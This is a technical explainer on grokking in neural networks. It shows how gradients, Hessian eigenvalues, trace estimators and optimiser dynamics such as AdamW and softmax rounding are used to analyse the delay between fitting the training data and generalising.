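# Gradients and Hessians as tools for explaining delayed generalisation in neural networks

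## What is delayed generalisation, and what do gradients and Hessians describe?

In delayed generalisation, or grokking, a neural network first gets nearly everything right on its training examples while failing on unseen ones. It becomes good at the unseen examples only after a long delay, often many times longer than the fitting took. In ordinary training, performance on training and unseen examples tends to improve together. Much of the research on grokking tries to establish what changes in the network during the delay. Two tools for this are the gradient and the Hessian, which are the first and second derivatives of the error that training reduces.

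Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the pattern in *Grokking* and named it after a verb from a Robert Heinlein novel. Their networks completed tables of operations on the whole numbers from 0 to 96, such as division modulo 97, where results wrap round to stay in that range. A small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on a random share of the cells and had to fill in the rest. The researchers compare this to a Sudoku, because the network received each number as a symbol, without digits or order, and could learn only from which equations hold.

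In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network trained on half of the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely changed before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. This is an extreme case. To show how late the change can come, they switched off weight decay, a technique described below, and allowed ten times their usual number of steps for this experiment.

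The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the training share was well above the minimum that the task needed, training and test accuracy rose nearly together, but the delay grew rapidly near that minimum. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, removing one per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the step budget, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table. A long period of poor test accuracy therefore does not, by itself, indicate that the network will generalise later.

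### The modular-addition run

A milder case is a better reference point. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. It has roughly 400,000 weights, excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols). The training set was half of the 9,409 possible sums, or half of 4,753 if a + b and b + a count as one. Even on the larger count, the network has about 85 weights per training example, which is ample room to store each answer separately. Power and colleagues had already shown that networks can memorise even wrong answers. They replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, and their networks still reached 100 per cent training accuracy.

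The addition network fitted the training half of its data in under 300 steps and reached full accuracy on the other half, the test set (both papers call it the validation set), near step 7,000. The plateau is the period between fitting and generalising when test accuracy stays low, and the onset is the step at which test accuracy starts its late rise. Notsawo and colleagues define the onset as the first step with test accuracy above zero. Taken literally, this definition is too loose, because random guessing among 97 answers is right about 1% of the time. In practice, the onset is when accuracy visibly climbs above chance. There is also no agreed delay beyond which a run counts as grokking. The blog post on the same work, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, leaves that threshold to each reader.

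Accuracy records only whether the network's top answer is correct. Training uses a finer measure, the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of ln 97, about 4.57, and one that is certain and correct has a loss of zero. The training loss is the average over the training set, and the test loss is the average over the test set. The two can diverge widely. In the division run, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again, so while test accuracy stayed near its minimum, the network was assigning less and less probability to the right answers.

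Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. Notsawo and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately and then applies the decay. With their settings (a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 1), the decay multiplies each weight by 0.9999 at every step. Decay alone would halve the weights in about 7,000 steps. The match with the time of generalisation may well be a coincidence, since the training loss counteracts the decay, but it does show that weight decay acts on a relevant timescale. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes to the training. In its summary of earlier work, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes stronger regularisation of this kind as a reliable way to make generalisation happen sooner. Weight decay is not always necessary,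 though, because the million-step division run generalised without it.

### Slope and curvature in many dimensions

Put all the weights of a network in one long list, w. The training loss L(w) is then a height over a space with as many dimensions as there are weights, and training is a walk downhill. For a small move d away from w, calculus gives an approximation to the new height:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

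Here g is the gradient, a vector with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The term g·d is the part of the change in loss that comes from the slope. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, d = −ηg, where η is the step size, or learning rate.

H is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes when weight j moves. A network with 400,000 weights has a Hessian with 160 billion entries. Notsawo and colleagues substitute the gradient-descent step into the formula and get a change in loss of −η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg. The first term always lowers the loss. The second raises it wherever the surface curves upward along the gradient. If the curvature or the step is large enough, the second term exceeds the first in size and the step raises the loss.

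The Hessian's eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular directions whose curvatures can be considered separately. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which is the curvature in that direction. Moving a distance t along a unit eigenvector v changes the loss, to second order, by t(g·v) + ½λt², where g is the gradient. The loss surface bends upward along v if λ is positive and downward if it is negative. If λ is zero, the surface has no second-order curvature in that direction, though higher-order terms may still bend it.

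Two summaries of these eigenvalues are common. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) calls the "worst-case curvature". It affects whether training is stable. Near a minimum, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot by more each time. The Hessian trace is the sum of all eigenvalues. As *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) explains, it summarises curvature over all directions, whereas the top eigenvalue measures only the largest. At a minimum, adding independent random noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the trace. A surface with one sharply curved direction and a surface with thousands of mildly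 curved ones can have the same trace but very different sharpness.

Where the gradient is zero, the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues help distinguish a minimum from a saddle. No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, while a saddle has both positive and negative ones, so the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Studies therefore report the smallest eigenvalue as well as the largest, because a clearly negative value means the loss can still decrease in some direction even where the gradient is zero.

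Basins and valleys are regions of weight space, so the Hessian at a single point cannot establish that either exists. A basin is the set of weights from which training leads to the same minimum, or to the same connected set of minima. A valley is a connected set of weights with near-zero training loss, flat along its floor and curved across it. An eigenvalue near zero is evidence of a flat direction at one point, but it does not show how far the floor extends or where it leads. The literature also uses these terms loosely. Notsawo and colleagues first describe a valley with almost no curvature in most directions and a great deal in a few, but later describe nearly the reverse, with high curvature in most directions and little in the rest.

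### A network with two weights

All of these terms have exact counterparts in a model small enough to work by hand. Let a network take a number, multiply it by a, and multiply the result by b. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, reads this as a two-layer linear network with a single neuron. Suppose its only training example has input 1 and target 1. With squared error the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

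The gradient has the entries (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a. The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the two remaining places. (*Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) writes out the same matrix for a general loss on a product of two weights, and *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) extends the gradient to any number of factors.)

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. This curve has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. On the curve, the Hessian's off-diagonal entries are 1 and its determinant, a²b² − 1, is zero, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is the trace, a² + b². The eigenvector for 0 is (a, −b), which points along the curve, and the eigenvector for a² + b² is (b, a), which points straight across it. Each branch is therefore the floor of a valley, with zero curvature along it and positive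 curvature across it.

| Weights (a, b) | Output | Loss | Eigenvalues | Loss after adding 0.1 to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 and 2 | 0.005 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 0 | 0 and 100.01 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | −1 and 1 | 0.5 |

The origin is a saddle, where the gradient is zero and the downhill directions run along the diagonal towards (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With very small steps, any run that starts with a + b > 0 ends on the positive branch, and any run that starts with a + b < 0 ends on the negative one, so the line a + b = 0 separates the two basins.

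In the first two rows of the table, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the network computes the same function, returning its input unchanged, but the sharpness is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. This difference affects training but not what the network does with new data. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is stable only for sharpness up to 20, so it would settle near the first point and move away from the second. Gan proves that, for any smooth loss on a product of two weights, the sharpness at a minimum is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by a² + b². Moving along the valley can therefore make the sharpness arbitrarily large.

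Weight decay favours a small a² + b², which equals the sharpness on the valley floor. If training starts at (10, 0.1) with a little weight decay, the weights slide along the valley until they are close to (1, 1). Sharpness falls about fiftyfold, yet the network computes almost exactly what it did before. A large change in the largest eigenvalue is therefore not enough to show that the network's output has changed much.

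### Why flatness was expected to matter

Researchers nevertheless had reasons to look at curvature, including the idea that flat minima generalise better. This idea goes back to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights where the error stays roughly constant. In a sharp minimum, a small change in the weights greatly increases the error, so the weights must be specified to many digits. In a flat minimum, fewer digits are enough, so the network has a shorter description. By the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the shortest account that fits the data, a network with a shorter description should overfit less. This last step relies on a principle of inference, not a theorem about neural networks.

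They also built an algorithm that searched for such regions, and first tried it on 200 noisy points from two classes, where even the best possible rule would misclassify 9.27 per cent. Ten networks with standard training had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained with the flatness search were at most 0.25 points above it. The search had also pruned the network to a single useful hidden unit, so the experiment could not separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of simplicity.

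The modern form of the claim comes mainly from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks on images and speech, once with small batches of 256 examples and once with large batches of a tenth of the training data. Training accuracy was high with both batch sizes, but in all six networks large batches led to sharper minima and lowered test accuracy, by up to about five percentage points. They measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the weights, which is related to the Hessian's top eigenvalue but takes less computation. They proposed that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of the basins of sharp minima.

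The effect is consistent in direction but varies much more in size. On handwritten digits, the large-batch network was more than 160 times as sharp as the small-batch one, and its test accuracy was 0.2 points lower. For a shallow image network on CIFAR-100, the large-batch version was about nine times as sharp and three points less accurate. Batch size may have affected sharpness and generalisation separately, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* soon argued that symmetries like the one in the two-weight model undermine most measures of flatness.

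Power and colleagues applied the hypothesis to grokking in their first paper, where they conjectured that noise in training drives the network towards flatter or simpler solutions. Batch noise cannot be the full explanation, since Notsawo and colleagues computed every step on the entire training set and their network still generalised. The network may still flatten for another reason, and grokking is an unusually good setting for testing whether it does. Keskar and colleagues had to compare finished networks that had been trained in different ways, whereas in a grokking run one can compare the same network at different steps. At steps 300 and 7,000 of the addition run, the architecture, data, optimiser and training accuracy are the same, but test accuracy has risen from very low to perfect. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) base their method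 on this gap in time between fitting the training data and generalising. They reason that a property that appears well before generalisation begins, or only after it, is a poor candidate for the cause.

Timing is limited evidence because the size of the weights and the network's confidence in its training answers change over the same steps, and either can change the Hessian independently of generalisation. Stronger evidence requires deliberately making a network flatter. The preprint *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) did this with one- and two-layer transformers, and the flatter networks continued to memorise.

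## How is curvature measured during training?

Comparing the same network at steps 300 and 7,000 requires measuring curvature at many points during training. Computing the whole Hessian each time is impractical even for a small transformer. The addition network has 400,000 weights, so its Hessian has 160 billion entries, which take up about 640 GB as 32-bit numbers. Symmetry halves the storage, but the work of finding all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of weights, here 6.4 × 10¹⁶. Computing exact spectra is practical only for much smaller networks. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, computed one for a digit classifier with 15,910 weights to check the accuracy of a faster method.

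The faster methods never write the Hessian down. They need only the vector Hv, the product of the Hessian with a chosen direction v.

### Multiplying by the Hessian

Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Barak Pearlmutter published an exact way to compute it in 1994, and *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) derives it in one line. Differentiating the number g·v with respect to the weights, where g is the gradient and v is treated as a constant, gives Hv. The software that computes gradients can also do this, with about as much computation as one more backward pass through the network. For the addition network, Hv takes up 1.6 MB.

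In the product model, g·v for v = (1, 1) is (ab − 1)(a + b). Its derivatives with respect to a and b at (10, 0.1) are 1.01 and 101, so Hv = (1.01, 101). Multiplying v by the full 2 × 2 Hessian gives the same vector.

A second way is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and take the difference:

Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)] / 2ε

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use this finite-difference form because it suits models whose weights are spread across many processors. It requires two gradient computations, and the result depends on the step ε between them. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. The preprint reports that the best ε for 32-bit numbers is 0.001 to 0.01, with errors of around 10⁻⁵. For bfloat16,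 a 16-bit format common in training, the best ε is about 0.1 and the errors are around 10⁻². On a language model with 160 million weights, large isolated eigenvalues were clearly visible for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 they disappeared, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

### The largest and smallest eigenvalues

Power iteration is the simplest way to find sharpness. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the vector gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. That eigenvalue is then vᵀHv, where v is the final vector. At (10, 0.1), one step from (1, 1) is enough, because multiplying by H gives (1.01, 101), which already points along the top eigenvector,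 (0.1, 10).

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, which near a saddle may not be the sharpness. If the eigenvalues run from −5 to 3, it returns −5, but the sharpness is 3. At the origin of the product model, where the eigenvalues are −1 and 1, it may never converge. Starting from (1, 0), it alternates between (0, −1) and (1, 0), and vᵀHv is 0 at every step.

A shift solves this and also gives the smallest eigenvalue. Power iteration is run on cI − H, where I is the identity matrix and c is a number at least as large as the top eigenvalue of H. Multiplying v by this matrix gives cv − Hv, so each step still needs one Hessian-vector product. The shifted eigenvalues are c − λ, so none is negative and the largest corresponds to the smallest λ. Subtracting that largest value from c gives the smallest eigenvalue of H. At the origin with c = 1, one step from (1,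 0) leads to (1, 1), whose shifted eigenvalue is 2. The smallest eigenvalue of H is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, and (1, 1) is the diagonal direction that leads down to the valley.

Shifted power iteration can be slow to find the smallest eigenvalue when the negative curvature is slight. Suppose the top eigenvalue is 100 and the two smallest are −0.1 and −0.05. After the shift, these two become 100.1 and 100.05, and it takes about 1,400 steps to halve the unwanted component relative to the wanted one. Stopping early overestimates the smallest eigenvalue, because vᵀHv lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues for any vector v of length 1. A clearly negative estimate is therefore good evidence of downward curvature, but an estimate near zero may only mean that the run stopped too soon.

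The Lanczos algorithm gets more from the same products. Power iteration discards each vector once it has the next, while Lanczos builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, … by the rule

βₖ₊₁qₖ₊₁ = Hqₖ − αₖqₖ − βₖqₖ₋₁, with αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ

and βₖ₊₁ chosen to give qₖ₊₁ length 1. After m steps, the α's and β's fill a small m × m matrix T, which is zero except on the diagonal and next to it. The eigenvalues of T approximate those of H, and the approximation is best at the two ends, so a single run gives both the sharpness and the smallest eigenvalue.

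Rounding errors also make the vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and T then acquires "ghost" copies of eigenvalues already found. The usual remedy is to make each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones again, as *Can Stability be Detrimental?* does, but this requires storing them. The addition network's 90 vectors take only 144 MB. For the 120-billion-weight language model that Granziol and Juarev measured, a single 32-bit vector takes 480 GB, so they ran just ten steps with no correction. Where memory is not the limit, the choice of solver matters less than whether it has converged. Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, use power iteration to find several top directions, removing each one before looking for the next, and note that Lanczos would work equally well.

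### The trace and the full spectrum

The trace also equals the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, and Hutchinson's estimator estimates it without computing those entries. The method draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes vᵀHv. This equals the sum of Hᵢᵢvᵢ² over the diagonal entries plus the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over the off-diagonal entries. Every vᵢ² is 1, so the diagonal sum is exactly the trace. The products vᵢvⱼ are equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the off-diagonal sum averages to zero over many draws.

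At (10, 0.1) the Hessian has 0.01 and 100 on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. The probes (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each give 102.01, and the probes (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each give 98.01. Their mean is 100.01, which is the trace, and any single probe is off by 2 per cent.

Yao and colleagues also allow probes with normally distributed entries, but here they would give a single estimate a standard deviation of about 141, against 2 for ±1 probes, because vᵢ² would vary from draw to draw. With either kind of probe, averaging n estimates divides the typical error by √n. At the origin, the two ±1 probes give −2 and 2, which average to a trace of zero. A trace near zero can therefore come from a flat surface or from upward and downward curvature that cancel.

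Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) estimates how all the eigenvalues are distributed. Ghorbani and colleagues describe it in these steps:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1.
2. Run Lanczos from it for m steps to obtain the small matrix T.
3. Find the eigenvalues of T and, for each one, the square of the first entry of its eigenvector. The squares add up to 1.
4. Place a narrow bell curve at each eigenvalue of T, scaled by its square.
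5. Repeat with new random vectors and average the curves.

The height of the true smoothed spectrum at any value t is the trace of a function of H, divided by the number of weights. SLQ estimates this trace with Hutchinson's estimator, using Lanczos to approximate the function. The approximation is good because the weighted sum over m points is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1, and such polynomials can closely fit a smooth bell curve. With 90 steps and ten random vectors, the estimate for the 15,910-weight network differed from the exact smoothed spectrum by an area of 0.0012, where the whole spectrum has an area of 1.

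That setting needs 900 Hessian-vector products per checkpoint. A hundred checkpoints would take 90,000, about 13 times as many as the gradient steps in the 7,000-step addition run. This is practical for grokking experiments but not for much larger networks. The computation for one random vector on an ImageNet network took Ghorbani and colleagues half as long as training the model.

SLQ is also poor at showing rare eigenvalues. One eigenvalue among 400,000 contributes 2.5 millionths of the area, and the bell curves, about 0.003 wide, blur anything closer to zero than that. Lanczos or shifted power iteration is better for finding a single downward direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the local learning coefficient to describe a low-loss region instead of the curvature at one point. This coefficient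 measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks.

### Where positive and negative curvature come from

An accurate eigenvalue still needs interpretation, and for that it helps to separate two sources of curvature. Let z be the network's outputs for one example before it turns them into probabilities. These outputs are called logits. The weights affect the loss only through z, so by the chain rule the slope for weight i is

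∂L/∂wᵢ = Σₖ rₖ ∂zₖ/∂wᵢ

where rₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to logit k. For cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss of the addition run, rₖ is the predicted probability of answer k minus its target of 1 or 0. It is the residual error. Differentiating a second time, the product rule gives one term in which the residual changes and one in which the slope of the logit changes:

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ rₖ∇²zₖ

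J is the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, S is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and ∇²zₖ is the Hessian of logit k. JᵀSJ is the Gauss-Newton term, and the sum over logits is the residual term. For a whole dataset, both terms are averages over the examples.

*Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and Ganguli, 2019) gives S for cross-entropy. Its diagonal entries are pₖ(1 − pₖ) and its off-diagonal entries are −pₖpₗ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. For any vector x, xᵀSx is the variance of an entry of x drawn with probabilities p. A variance cannot be negative, so the Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues. The same is true for the squared error of the product model, where S is 1. Any negative eigenvalues of the Hessian therefore come from the residual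 term.

In the product model, z = ab, so J = (b, a), the residual is ab − 1, and ∇²z has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. At the origin, J is zero, so the Hessian consists entirely of the residual term and has eigenvalues −1 and 1. On the valley floor, where ab = 1, the residual is zero, so only the Gauss-Newton term remains.

Real networks follow this pattern fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a small image collection, Ghorbani and colleagues saw the large negative eigenvalues vanish within 400 steps, under 1 per cent of training. At the end of training, the squares of the negative eigenvalues came to 0.025 on their scale, against 0.179 for the positive ones. On ImageNet, which their network could not fit completely, the figures were 0.025 and 0.036 respectively. They suspect that earlier studies found almost no negative curvature because those studies used datasets small enough to fit perfectly.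 A grokking network on the plateau has also fitted its training data, so its training loss should have little negative curvature there, however badly the network does on unseen examples.

A smallest eigenvalue of −0.001 late in training may be tiny only because all the curvature is tiny, so it is worth comparing with the largest eigenvalue at the same step. With squared error, S (the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs) stays fixed while the residuals vanish, so the Gauss-Newton term dominates. With cross-entropy and a confident correct answer, both terms of the Hessian shrink together. If p is the probability of that answer, the residual has size 1 − p and the corresponding entry of S is p(1 − p), and these are almost equal when p is close to 1. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) derives the general version, in which the same exponential factor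 multiplies both terms once the loss is low.

### Confidence flattens the surface

This shared factor also allows curvature to fall without any change in the network's answers, which matters more for claims about flatness. For a binary output, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a logit of 0, 0.0066 at a logit of 5 and 0.000045 at a logit of 10. Suppose a network answers every training example correctly with a logit of 5, and someone doubles the weights of its last layer. Every logit becomes 10. The answers stay the same on all examples, seen or unseen, but S falls by a factor of about 146. The derivatives in J double for the earlier layers, which offsets this fall by at most a factor of four, so the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton term falls at least 36-fold.

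Fort and Ganguli show that growth in the scale of the logits and their derivatives can by itself produce a curvature curve that looks like evidence of learning. They replaced both with random numbers and imitated training by increasing their scale. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian first rose, as the derivatives grew, and then fell, as the probabilities settled near 0 and 1. Their model has no test set and nothing that could generalise. In a real image network, they found that the logits, their derivatives and the weights all grew during training.

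Granziol tested the reverse case. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller and the network less confident, so it should raise curvature even when it improves generalisation. He trained logistic regression, a network with no hidden layers, on handwritten digits with three strengths of decay:

| Decay strength | Validation accuracy (%) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48 | 12.26 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00 | 14.17 |
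| 0.0005 | 94.08 | 15.84 |

The gains in accuracy are small, but the example is unusually easy to interpret because the loss of logistic regression is convex. There are no separate basins, so a difference in sharpness cannot mean that one run reached a better basin than another. Granziol found the same effect in a network with a hidden layer, where decay increased sharpness and raised test accuracy from 94.4 to 96.7 per cent.

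A drop in sharpness during a grokking run is therefore ambiguous without knowing how the logits changed. When p is near 1, the cross-entropy loss is also close to 1 − p, so dividing the sharpness by the training loss roughly corrects for much of the effect of confidence. It does not correct for the growth of J, which researchers have to track separately.

### Choices that change the reading

Two studies can report different curvature for the same network even if they use the same algorithm. The most basic reason is that one may differentiate the training loss and the other the test loss. On the plateau, the training residuals are near zero and the test residuals are large, so the test loss can have strong negative curvature at weights where the training loss has almost none. The training loss defines the surface on which the optimiser moves, while the Hessian of the test loss depends on the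 test labels, which the network learns to predict late for reasons the Hessian is meant to help explain.

Measured curvature also depends on whether the Hessian includes the weight-decay penalty. Adding a penalty of ½μ‖w‖² to the loss adds μ to every eigenvalue. With μ = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.5 becomes +0.5, and the trace of the addition network's Hessian rises by 400,000. AdamW applies its decay outside the loss, so the penalty enters the Hessian only if researchers add it explicitly. If they leave it out, the network can settle at a point where decay balances a nonzero training gradient. The signs of the training-loss eigenvalues then no longer distinguish minima from saddles.

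Some studies measure curvature one layer at a time. The traces of the layers add up to the trace of the network, but the eigenvalues do not combine so simply. The sharpness of one layer cannot exceed that of the whole network, and measuring layers separately can miss a saddle. At the origin of the product model, for example, each weight alone has zero curvature, but the Hessian for both weights has eigenvalues −1 and 1. To test how much the Hessian entries that link different layers matter, Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a language model with 600 million weights by random vectors, with and without those entries. Dropping the entries produced an average error 0.94 times as large as the correct result.

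Measuring curvature on a batch instead of the full training set saves time but biases the extreme eigenvalues. Averaged over batches, the largest eigenvalue is at least as high as its full-data value and the smallest is at least as low, while the trace matches its full-data value. The bias may be slight when the data are plentiful and similar. Granziol and Juarev measured the spectrum of their 160-million-weight model on 30 times as much text and saw no meaningful change. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a new batch for each Lanczos run because their theory concerns the average behaviour of noisy training. Modular addition has fewer than 5,000 training examples, so there is little reason not to use them all.

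The spacing between checkpoints limits how well the order of events during training can be determined. Tuci and colleagues ran grokking experiments on a two-layer network with 32 hidden units and measured curvature at 100 evenly spaced points over 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data), or once every 200 epochs. A spike that lasts 50 epochs has a three in four chance of falling between two readings. If sharpness and test accuracy both change between the same two readings, the data cannot show which changed first.

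Numerical precision matters most when the training loss is close to zero, which is when grokking happens. For a binary output, the predicted probability p of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 6 in bfloat16. Computing 1 − p then gives zero, and the example drops out of both the gradient and the Hessian, so rounding makes the loss surface look perfectly flat for that example.

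## What does the gradient do while test accuracy stays flat?

Even in exact arithmetic, the gradient of the training loss shrinks along with the residuals once a network fits its training data. Rounding is the extreme case of this change. Notsawo and colleagues note that, with very small steps, the training loss falls at a rate proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so a training loss that has levelled off implies a small gradient.

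The weights can keep moving while test accuracy stays flat, though not necessarily in a useful direction. A small update d changes the test loss by about h·d, where h is the gradient of the test loss. Test performance can stay poor because d is short, because d is nearly perpendicular to h, or because d increases the test loss. In the million-step division run, test loss rose during the plateau, so the weights were moving, and on balance in the wrong direction.

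The update also combines two forces. AdamW changes each weight w by

−η [u / (√v + ε) + λw]

where u is a running average of recent training-loss gradients for that weight, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. The term λw is the pull of weight decay, which does not depend on the data at all.

### Small gradients and large steps

If the gradient for a weight stays at g, then u is g and √v is the absolute value of g. Their ratio is 1 or −1 even when g is small, as long as g is much larger than ε. Adam therefore keeps taking nearly full steps long after plain gradient descent has almost stopped.

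The gradient shrinks as the logit margin m grows, where m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the wrong logits' exponentials. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and for large m the gradient with respect to the correct logit has a size of about e⁻ᵐ. The table gives the steps for a weight whose gradient stays at that size, at the addition run's learning rate of 0.0001.

| Margin | Size of gradient | Gradient descent step | Adam step |
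|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Rounding erases any change smaller than about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ to a 32-bit weight of 0.1, so the gradient descent steps at margins of 15 and 20 would leave the weight unchanged. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on addition modulo 113 with plain gradient descent and observed that, as the gradient shrank, a growing share of the updates had no effect on the stored weights.

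Adam's step depends more on the consistency of the gradient than on its size. With the usual averaging constant of 0.9, a gradient that flips sign at every step shrinks u to about 5 per cent of g, while √v is unchanged. A steady gradient therefore moves a weight about 19 times as far per step as an alternating one of the same size. Over the 6,700 steps between fitting and generalising in the addition run, a weight with a perfectly steady gradient could move by 0.67.

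At first, weight decay often moves the weights less than the loss gradient does. With λ = 1, it moves a weight of 0.1 by 0.00001 per step, a tenth of a full Adam step. The two effects balance when the size of the gradient is roughly ελ|w|. Since the gradient shrinks as e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, predict that the margin stops growing near ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε. For a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31, the final margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for three values of ε, against predictions of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. So under AdamW the loss gradient still affects the weights after training accuracy is perfect, although drift under weight decay may still explain the delay.

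### Growth along the weights

Much of this movement may not change the network's answers. Multiplying all the logits for one example by a number slightly above 1 changes the loss at the rate −Σⱼ pⱼ(zₜ − zⱼ), where t is the correct answer and pⱼ is the predicted probability of answer j. This rate is negative whenever the correct logit is the largest. Once the network has fitted every training example, scaling up its outputs therefore always lowers the training loss without changing which answer ranks first.

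Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. In many networks without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by c raised to the number of layers. In the product model, for example, doubling both weights quadruples the output. The weight vector in such networks therefore points in a direction of naïve loss minimisation, and it is easy to measure how closely the updates follow it.

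Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. After the networks had fitted the data, the cosine similarity between updates and weights rose quickly, reaching 0.9 in the output layers. In a fully connected network with 200 hidden units, the output layer has 22,600 weights, and a random update would typically have a similarity of about 0.007, so the alignment is far too strong to be chance. The network still moves in other directions, because at a similarity of 0.9 the part of an update perpendicular to the weights has 44 per cent of the update's length. The growth in the outputs also lowers the measured curvature.

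### How rounding removes part of the gradient

If nothing opposes its growth, the margin eventually exceeds what the computer can represent. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing each exponential e^zₖ by the sum of all of them. To avoid overflow, software first subtracts the largest logit from every logit. For a correctly answered example, the sum then becomes 1 + e⁻ˣ, where x is the margin.

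The next 32-bit floating-point number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. Addition rounds to the nearest available number, so 1 + e⁻ˣ becomes exactly 1 once e⁻ˣ is smaller than half that gap, 2⁻²⁴. This happens at x = 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. The sum therefore still rounds up at x = 16, where e⁻ˣ is 1.13 × 10⁻⁷, but rounds to 1 at x = 17, where e⁻ˣ is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. In 64-bit arithmetic the threshold is about 36.7. Prieto and colleagues use the full gap instead of half of it, which gives a 32-bit threshold of about 15.9.

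Barron and colleagues give an example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. The true gradient has the entries −3.05 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, which add up to zero. The standard calculation returns exactly 0 for the first entry and leaves the other two intact. Prieto and colleagues named this Softmax Collapse. The wrong answers' entries don't vanish until the margin reaches about 88.

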